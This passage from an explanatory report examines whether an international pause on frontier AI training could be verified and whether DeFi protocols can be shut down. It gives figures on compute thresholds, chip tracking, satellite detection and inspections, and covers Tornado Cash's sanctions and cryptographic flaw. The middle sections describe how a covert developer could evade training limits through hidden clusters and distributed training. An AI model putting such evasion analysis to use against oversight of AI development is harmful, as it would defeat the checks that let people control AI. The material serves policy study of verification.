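Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It is strongest for weaknesses that a rival would soon find anyway, since a pause would then only shorten the warning that defenders get. It is weaker against the officials' fear of theft, because one more month of research might produce a working attack that could be stolen years before most organisations have changed their systems. The case for a pause depends on how far ahead the American laboratories are and how well they can guard what they find. If they are only months ahead, the time is better spent replacing the vulnerable cryptography as fast as possible. Both companies are already doing this, and it requires no agreement with China.

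## Could anyone check that AI development had stopped?

A government willing to stop if its rivals stop still needs to know whether they have. Inspectors could look for the chips used to train AI, the data centres that house them and the people who run them. These are much easier to find in a large project than in a small one, and better algorithms make small projects more capable every year.

### A compute limit in chips and days

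Most detailed plans rely on a compute threshold, which limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. These calculations are counted in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. The strictest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to get approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

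Other plans are much looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight, including two by Miotti and Aguirre that ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Union and California already have thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. But developers who cross them have to test their models or disclose information, not stop, as Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

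According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), 16 H100s can perform 15,840 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they average 40% of their full speed, they perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day and would take about 1,830 days, or five years, to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). The table compares this with larger clusters, and with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI.

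| Chips | Time to reach MIRI's limit | Time to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| One rack of 72 newer Nvidia GB200 chips | 6 months | 245 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 5 months |

So a cluster small enough to go unregistered would need five years to exceed the training limit on its own. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed it in a working day, so an annual visit would be useless there.

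### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest thing to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record every chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain, though a full international register is still a proposal.

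It would also miss chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips.

Public estimates of who uses the chips are even less exact. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Inspectors would need the companies' own records. They would also need records from companies other than the leading developers, because the top five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use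 most AI compute*.

The register would have to be almost complete to be useful. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Diverting half a percent of them would supply a hidden cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s.

### Finding the data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers to get rid of the heat. These are unusual on a building with only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, so a satellite can pick it out without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a whole facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre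 container.

Electricity records have much the same limitation. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also belong to a smelter or to one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. A site with 100 H100s is hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of businesses that size.

Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to find sites holding 15% of frontier AI chips, although it looked only for the biggest sites. It has also estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Sites that a government was trying to hide would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones than open research suggests.

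### Checking what the chips did

Most proposed pauses would allow existing models to keep running, so an inspector who found a data centre would still need to work out whether it was training a new one. The inspector could ask the owner for a log of everything the chips had done, choose some entries at random and run them again on a computer that both sides trust. If the results matched, the inspector could account for the chip time in the log, but any unlogged time could have gone into a secret training run.

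The accounting would have to be very accurate, because 1% of a month's chip time in a data centre with 100,000 H100s is enough to train a model at MIRI's limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check the log. Security features inside the chips could record their work, devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure the chips' power use to check it against the work the owner had declared. The researchers think each could eventually be reliable, but that cheats will probably be able to get round all three until engineers solve several problems.

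Some of that work is under way. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes software that distinguishes training from other work by a chip's memory and power use, without reading its data. Another project showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly, which makes it harder to hide information in small discrepancies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The device is still a schematic design, and it could not find undeclared clusters. A more ambitious proposal would block chips from starting a large training run until several governments had signed a cryptographic approval, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype.

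Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could start immediately, but that most other methods need years of development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is a little more optimistic, and estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, an inspector who can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing could insist that the owner switch them off. Inspectors can easily check that chips are off, but switching them off also deprives people of AI services that the pause was meant to allow.

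### Staff and whistleblowers

A secret AI project needs staff, any of whom might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. The approach is modelled on a US programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could copy it without new technology, and could offer asylum to foreign informants and their families.

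Inspectors could also interview researchers, or work full-time inside AI companies. The US nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's outside evaluators have somewhat similar access, but they check its safety practices, not whether training has stopped. Surprise visits have a less encouraging precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but none has ever done so.

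These methods can miss a project whose staff are few, loyal or frightened. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor. But interviews will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a copy of a model is much harder to find than a missing scientist.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites a halving of compute needs every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from a MIRI analysis of how quickly later developers catch up with existing models, which is what someone breaking a pause would be trying to do.

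The next table applies three rates of algorithmic improvement to a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle columns show how much compute the same result would have needed with the starting algorithms. The last column shows when the run could match Grok 4, counting from the algorithms xAI used to train it.

| Improvement each year | After one year | After two years | Time to match Grok 4 |
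|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 years |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | Nearly 6 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 18 months |

The slowest rate is the one Rahman assumes for a world in which MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as chips.

Governments could keep lowering the limit for an unregistered cluster, but if algorithms improved threefold each year, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible, so their treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

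A single discovery could weaken the compute limit without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

### Training across many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites. Chips in a data centre exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site typically trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes over the internet.

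The 72-billion-parameter model that Wu described is the best-known example from 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that contributors could join and leave freely during training. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and that the model performs roughly as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run in which 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

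Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a range for the largest earlier runs. The figure for this year's frontier models is an informal estimate from the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*.

| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Largest internet runs to December 2025 | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | About 800 to 8,000 |
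| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, the *Agora* run, July 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | About 19,000 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Largest frontier models, 2026 | About 10²⁷ | 0.5 |

None of the internet training runs exceeded the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, but all of them would have needed approval under it. A 2025 Epoch AI study found that internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

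Crypto tokens could help developers keep training models during a pause by paying others to contribute. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes Gauntlet, a system that uses a blockchain to pay anonymous contributors according to how much their work improves the model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another network, which pays tokens in proportion to the work each machine does. Epoch AI estimates how large such a network could become by comparing it to Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI infrastructure could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

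A network that pays contributors in tokens might have no company in charge that a government could order to stop. But an inspector could join a network that is open to anyone, and contributors might leave if exchanges refused to trade the token. Token payments are more useful for defying a pause openly than for evading it in secret.

Anyone running a secret network would have to pay for their own chips. Rahman simulated training across sites that were all below MIRI's registration limit and concluded that a determined developer could exceed the MIRI, EU and California thresholds. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments, and efficiency falls sharply in the largest runs. MIRI has since changed its draft so that the limit also covers the chips' memory. Rahman estimates that a developer evading the revised limit would need about five times as many sites to train an equally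 good model.

### Progress without a large training run

A limit on large training runs would not prevent gains from post-training or from extra compute when a model is used. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. MIRI's draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found no other numerical limit of this kind in the eight plans.

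Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

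Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training comes too late. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so even an honest government could not prove it had deleted every copy. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments have to act before such a model exists. If they did not, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it.

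MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, including those they have already downloaded, because MIRI's researchers do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But *The Closing Window* also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a more harmful successor. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so it is becoming harder to argue that no existing model meets that definition.

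### Would a cheat expect to be caught?

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that nobody could prove a pause was holding everywhere. The Internet Governance Project doubts that rival states would even admit inspectors. But a pause doesn't need perfect detection if the risk of getting caught is high enough to deter cheating. A cheat has to keep every site secret and every employee quiet, because an inspector needs only one good lead.

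Suppose each secret site has a 1% chance of being exposed each year, independently of the others. Over two years, inspectors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one site if there were 100, but only about a 10% chance if there were five. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be slightly larger than the gain from cheating if there were 100 sites, and about ten times the gain if there were five.

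MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and would be very unlikely to stay hidden. In Rahman's simulation, the network needs far fewer sites, especially for a training run only slightly above MIRI's limit. Distributed training can also continue after losing a site, so inspectors who found one would have to use it to find the others quickly.

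The chance of catching a violation also depends on who is cheating. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against governments, which can hide a project in a military base and punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates a chip register that verified locations as only moderately effective against governments. Even a small chance of prison could deter a company's directors, but the risk of being caught may not deter a government. The Soviet Union openly broke the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961.

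Deterrence could still slow the erosion of the limit. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If the guess is roughly right, a ban could be useful even if inspectors never found the remaining researchers.

### Months or decades

A pause of a few months is much easier to check. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, an eighth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Algorithms improving threefold a year would get only about 1.7 times better in that time. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest data centres and the best-known companies without worrying much about anyone else.

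After three years of the same progress, the hidden cluster could train a model as good as Grok 4 in under two months. *The Closing Window* therefore predicts that governments would need some restrictions on research to make a pause last longer than a few months. Barnett and Scher would start with a short pause and use it to plan a long moratorium.

MIRI's treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping it until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Whether the limit could last that long depends mostly on the research ban. If the ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a training run at the limit would take 15 years to match Grok 4, a model that MIRI's researchers would leave in use anyway. If research continued at its usual pace, it would take less than six years.

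A short pause, by contrast, might end before engineers could finish the tools for checking it. If governments called one now, they would have to rely on satellites, informants and visiting inspectors, and on switching off the power. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments start registering chips and developing verification technology before deciding whether to pause. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

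## Can a DeFi protocol be stopped once it is running?

A DeFi protocol is easier to find than a hidden cluster of AI chips, because its address and transactions are public, but finding someone who can turn it off is difficult. Even a protocol with no owner depends on websites, stablecoins, exchanges and the computers that run the blockchain, and the people who control each of these can interrupt part of the service.

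| Point of control | Who can act | How fast | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause function or admin key | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes to days | Other protocols, and copies of the code |
| Token-holder vote | Holders with enough votes | Days or weeks | Everything, until the change takes effect |
| Website | Its operator or hosting company | Minutes to hours | The contract, for anyone who can reach it another way |
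| Transaction processing | Block builders and validators in many countries | Seconds, once they decide | Any transaction that a remaining builder accepts |
| Stablecoin | Its issuer | Minutes, or as long as a court order takes | Ether and other tokens that have no issuer |
| On-ramps and off-ramps | Exchanges and payment firms | Hours to days | Dealings between people who already own crypto |
| Legal liability | Police, prosecutors and courts | Months to years | The contract |

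### Keys and votes

If a contract has a pause function, the holder of the admin key can trigger it with one transaction, which usually takes effect within seconds. Most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and reaching enough of the people who have to sign.

In April 2026 a committee called the Security Council froze stolen money on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. The council has 12 elected members, and any nine can approve emergency action. The thieves, who had robbed KelpDAO on 18 April, used stolen tokens as collateral on Aave, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Some of the proceeds reached an address on Arbitrum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council moved 30,766 ether to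 a frozen wallet, which only a further decision under Arbitrum's governance rules can unlock.

The council completed the freeze late on 20 April, about two days after the theft, using information from law enforcement about the thieves' identity. The Defiant reports in *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* that other users noticed nothing, but that the freeze covered only about a quarter of the stolen money and the thieves soon began moving funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin. The council had no power over either blockchain.

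The council had enough power over Arbitrum, though, to take the stolen ether without the thief's private key. A court with authority over enough council members could presumably order them to freeze a protocol's money in the same way.

The operators of a small network can stop all of it. On 3 December an attacker forged a price update on Hydration, a DeFi network, that made a little collateral appear worth billions of dollars, and borrowed about $2.23 million against it. Molly White, who tracks crypto failures, reports that Hydration paused its network. But the attacker moved 361 ether and 1.35 million dollar-pegged tokens to Ethereum, worth roughly $1.9 million in all. The pause also stopped Hydration's honest users, and it did not recover that money.

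Votes by token holders are slower, often deliberately. In 2021 a faulty upgrade made the lending protocol Compound give away tens of millions of dollars' worth of its own tokens. Its founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change had to go through a seven-day governance process. Such delays give users time to leave before a change they dislike takes effect, but they make votes poorly suited to emergencies.

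Voters also can't change parts of a protocol that its code doesn't let them control. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, has a token whose holders vote on proposals. According to Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an attacker gained full control of the voting in May 2023, and the token's price fell 40%. But Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to alter its main contracts in 2020, so the attacker could not have paused them even with every vote.

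### The website and the computers behind it

A company that runs a protocol's website can remove a service from the site within minutes. In July 2021 Uniswap Labs, which runs the best-known site for the Uniswap exchange, removed about 100 tokens from that site. Traders could still buy and sell the tokens through another site or by using the exchange's smart contracts directly.

Websites can also block the wrong people. In August 2022, someone sent small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash to well-known crypto users, who had no way to refuse it. Aave's website then temporarily shut some of them out because its screening software had flagged their addresses. Aave's contracts would still have accepted their transactions.

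Stopping a transaction on the blockchain itself takes much wider cooperation. Specialised companies called builders now choose the transactions for most Ethereum blocks. A randomly chosen validator, the proposer, then picks one of the blocks on offer, usually the one that pays most. New York Fed researchers point out that users, builders and proposers can each affect how well a blockchain resists censorship (*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?*, Liberty Street Economics blog).

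A rough calculation shows how many block producers would have to cooperate to stop a transaction. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if a share *s* of blocks is open to a transaction, it waits 12 ÷ *s* seconds on average. The wait is 24 seconds if that share is half, two minutes at 10%, 20 minutes at 1% and more than three hours at 0.1%. A boycott by 99% of the industry would therefore be a nuisance to someone moving savings, but it could ruin a trader who needs to add collateral before a loan crosses its limit.

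Validators could go further and reject every block that contains a forbidden transaction. If a majority did so, the transaction would stay off the main record, but the network might split, as it did after the rescue of The DAO's investors. Brownworth and colleagues found no attempt to reject blocks because they contained Tornado Cash transactions.

### Stablecoins and exchanges

Many protocols depend on stablecoins. According to the Congressional Research Service, the GENIUS Act of 2025, the main US law on stablecoins, requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions.

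A company that can freeze funds still has to decide when to do so. The thieves who robbed the Drift protocol on 1 April 2026 sent about $230 million in USDC between blockchains through a bridge owned by Circle, the coin's issuer, and Circle didn't stop them. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026) contrasts this with a few days earlier, when Circle froze accounts in connection with a sealed US civil case.

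Circle's strategy chief, Dante Disparte, replied that the company freezes coins only when the law compels it to, and called for clearer rules that would allow faster action (Okoth, 2026, *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC*). That policy would explain both decisions, but it also gives a thief time to exchange USDC for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, before a court issues an order. If Circle acted on its own suspicions, it would freeze coins faster, but it would probably also lock more honest customers out of their money by mistake.

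Issuers could also freeze the address of a whole protocol. An address on Circle's blocklist can't send or receive USDC. Suppose a borrower owes 7,000 USDC to a frozen lending contract and has 5 ether in it as collateral. The borrower can't repay the loan to recover the ether, the lender can't withdraw, and keepers can't repay the debt if the price of ether falls. The freeze would stop the protocol's USDC lending without changing its code, but it would expose the lender to a loss that the code was supposed to prevent.

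Exchanges can refuse deposits from a listed address or stop customers from withdrawing to one. These restrictions matter most to people who want to turn their crypto into ordinary money, and may hardly affect someone who is paid in crypto and spends it without converting it.

### Going after the people who wrote the code

Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz (2026), three law professors at Duke University, propose in *Regulating DeFi Platforms* to require developers to build in the kind of customer checks and record-keeping that banks and brokers carry out for regulators. They would also hold the people who build, operate and maintain a platform accountable for it.

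Fletcher and colleagues' main example is Forsage, which prosecutors described as a $340 million pyramid and Ponzi scheme. Its founders promised investors automatic returns from smart contracts but took some of the money for themselves. Fletcher and colleagues write that the founders also tampered with the contracts while presenting Forsage as decentralised. "Decentralised" can be just a sales claim, so a regulator should check who controls a protocol before concluding that it can't be stopped.

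Forsage also shows how slow this approach is. Authorities in the Philippines ordered its promoters to stop in September 2020, but US prosecutors did not announce charges until February 2023, and the four people they charged were Russian nationals. Fletcher and colleagues accept that their plan would need a lot of cooperation between countries. The plan suits future protocols, and existing ones that somebody can still change, better than it suits contracts that have no key, because nobody can add a safeguard to those.

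### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the best test of what happens when a government uses nearly all these methods against a contract that nobody can alter. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, in a pool with other people's deposits, and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. Their privacy depends on how many people have deposited, and a sole depositor has none. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing which of them made a given withdrawal.

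On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The Treasury had never before sanctioned a smart contract of this kind. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions from Tornado Cash addresses. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC held at those addresses, but most of the money was in ether, which Circle could not freeze.

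Brownworth and colleagues compared Tornado Cash's activity before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The fall in use made the service worse for everyone who stayed. For someone who wanted 1,000 other deposits to follow their own before withdrawing, the wait would have risen from about six days before the sanctions to more than three weeks afterwards, even counting all the pools together.

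People withdrew heavily from Tornado Cash's pools after the sanctions, but deposits then slowly built up again. On average, the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held about 4,300 ether less. This comparison probably makes the recovery look stronger than it was, because the earlier averages include 2020, when the new pools were still filling. Still, the researchers found that most pools came close to their earlier peaks or passed them.

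The sanctions had a delayed effect on builders, the companies that process transactions. During the first year, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. On 17 August 2023, a US court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving those transactions out. Nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions from the large builders in the study then went through Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks. By the earlier formula, that share would still get a transaction through in about two minutes.

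Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because so much of it depended on one block builder, Titan. But anyone can become a builder, so another company, even a small one, could have taken Titan's place. They also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned 15–23% less in priority fees than other blocks, and infer that the builders and proposers had philosophical reasons for accepting these transactions. But some may have been outside US jurisdiction or never set up a filter.

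Use of Tornado Cash was growing again by August 2024, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024). Three months later, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in favour of six Ethereum users who had sued the Treasury over the sanctions. The sanctions law allows the government to block foreign "property". The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep anyone else from using them.

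Stone (2026) reports in *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* that the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The ruling does not protect a contract that somebody can still alter, and Congress could rewrite the law to cover unalterable contracts too. Until it does, developers who want to keep a protocol off the list have a good reason to give up the power to alter it.

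A protocol's developers can still go to prison. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a second founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Stone reports that the retrial on those two charges will start on 26 April 2027. US prosecutors have also charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, who has not stood trial.

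The retrial will take place more than four and a half years after the sanctions. The cases may well discourage other developers, but none of the defendants could have ended the service by pleading guilty.

### A flaw that nobody can repair

On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that BN254, part of the cryptography behind Tornado Cash, "should now be treated as insecure". BN254 is an elliptic curve, a kind of mathematical structure that many cryptographic systems are built on. A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they had not named any algorithms.

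Tornado Cash uses the curve for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Each depositor chooses a secret, and the contract stores a scrambled version of it. To withdraw, the depositor proves that they know a secret matching one of the stored entries, without showing which. The contract also records a one-time code so that nobody can use the same deposit twice. The contract would accept a forged proof as valid, so anyone who could make one could withdraw money without having deposited any.

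The Foundation did not explain the weakness or estimate what an attack would cost. Justin Drake, one of its researchers, wrote separately that there was a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than it holds. White puts its holdings at about $491 million, with another $87 million in Railgun and $9 million in Privacy Pools, two other privacy services that use the same curve. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

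Nobody had an admin key to pause withdrawals while developers worked on a repair, so the Foundation could only ask users to take their money out over the following weeks without panicking or rushing. That advice is sensible for the group but hard for each user to follow, because if a thief forged withdrawals, the last depositors to leave would get nothing. Everyone therefore has a reason to go first, as in a run on a stablecoin. But each departure also reduces the privacy of the remaining depositors, who have fewer others to hide among.

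Other points of control would help little. Builders could refuse new deposits and let withdrawals through, but they couldn't tell a forged withdrawal from a real one either. A change to Ethereum's rules could move the money, but it would need the same broad agreement as the 2016 rescue, this time for a service that many people associate with crime.

The warning may do more to empty Tornado Cash than the sanctions did, because it gives even the most committed users a reason to leave. But it won't close the protocol, because the contracts will keep accepting deposits from people who haven't read the warning, even after everyone who has read it leaves.

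### Two government bans on a different activity

China tried to eliminate cryptocurrency nationwide in 2021. In May, its government promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading, and provinces began ordering miners to close. On 24 September, the central bank and nine other authorities declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, including services that foreign exchanges provided to people in China.

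Mining uses so much electricity and specialised equipment that large sites are fairly easy to find. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group, estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July. Bitcoin's total computing power roughly halved between May and July.

Much of the equipment moved to other countries. The American share of Bitcoin's computing power rose from 17% in April to 38% the following January, and Kazakhstan's also grew quickly. By the end of 2021 Bitcoin had recovered all the computing power it had lost.

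China's own estimated share of global mining also recovered, from zero in July 2021 to 22% that September, according to Cambridge researchers. The zero was probably wrong. The researchers work out locations from miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise, and they suspected that many had kept mining in secret and later became less careful about hiding. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that China had 14% of global mining, a large share for an illegal industry but less than a third of what it had before the ban.

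The ban on trading had similarly mixed results. Huobi, one of the most popular exchanges among Chinese customers, stopped accepting new customers from the mainland and closed existing accounts by the end of the year. But in 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that users in China had traded about $90 billion in crypto-related assets on Binance in a single month, more than users in any other country. Some business may have moved into DeFi. Within days of the September announcement, trading on dYdX, a decentralised exchange, briefly exceeded trading on Coinbase, the largest American exchange. But dYdX was also rewarding its traders with free tokens at the time, so the increase can't be attributed to the ban alone.

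New York's measure was much narrower, and it was a true moratorium. In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that barred the state for two years from issuing new permits to fossil-fuel power plants that generate electricity for on-site crypto mining. Miners who bought power from the grid could continue, as could plants that already had permits or had applied to renew them. Greenidge, whose gas-fired plant had prompted much of the campaign for the law, kept mining while it fought the state over its permit.

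Some miners may have left before the law took effect. Citing figures from the mining company Foundry, CNBC reported in June 2022, after the legislature had passed the bill, that New York's share of US mining had fallen from about 20% to 10% within months. Cheap power elsewhere was also attracting miners, so it is unclear how much of the fall the bill caused. The moratorium expired in November 2024. It had prevented the particular kind of new plant it covered in New York, but Bitcoin's total computing power had grown while it was in force.

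Neither case directly tests a ban on DeFi. The Congressional Research Service writes that mining can "arguably" count as DeFi because unconnected participants do it by fixed rules, but Ethereum, which hosts most DeFi services, stopped using miners in September 2022. Shutting down every mining site in the world would not stop any loans on Ethereum. The validators that replaced miners don't need warehouses full of machines, so the electricity records that help officials find miners would be much less useful for finding validators.

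When Ethereum still had miners, though, China's ban affected them. Sparkpool, a Chinese group that handled more than a fifth of Ethereum's mining, closed within a week of the September announcement, but Ethereum's DeFi protocols kept running.

### Ending a protocol or shrinking it

A government can shut down a protocol if someone holds a key that controls it and the authorities can reach that person. Otherwise, the government can only make the protocol smaller, slower and more expensive to use. Whether that is enough depends on why the government is acting.

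A partial shutdown could be enough to address Hilary Allen's worry about a financial crisis, because a protocol that has lost most of its users and has no connection to banks is unlikely to cause one. It would do less to address Manuel Aráoz's worry about theft, because a thief can still take whatever remains. Tornado Cash had $491 million at risk more than four years after the sanctions. A partial shutdown would also do little to restrain an AI agent that needs only one working route for its payments.

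Raising the cost of hiding a payment's origin can also drive away ordinary users while criminals stay. Suppose the service is worth 1% of a payment's value to someone who wants privacy from neighbours, and 30% to a thief who would otherwise have trouble spending the money. If enforcement measures raised the cost to 5%, only the thief would keep using it. The data from Tornado Cash only partly fit this pattern, because the smaller pools recovered better than the 100-ether pool, where large sums would be easiest to move. Brownworth and colleagues think this may mean that ordinary users still found the service attractive. The 100-ether pool may have had too little activity left to hide very large transfers, in which case shrinking the protocol did hinder some of the people the Treasury was targeting.

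## What narrower limits could work where a general pause would not?

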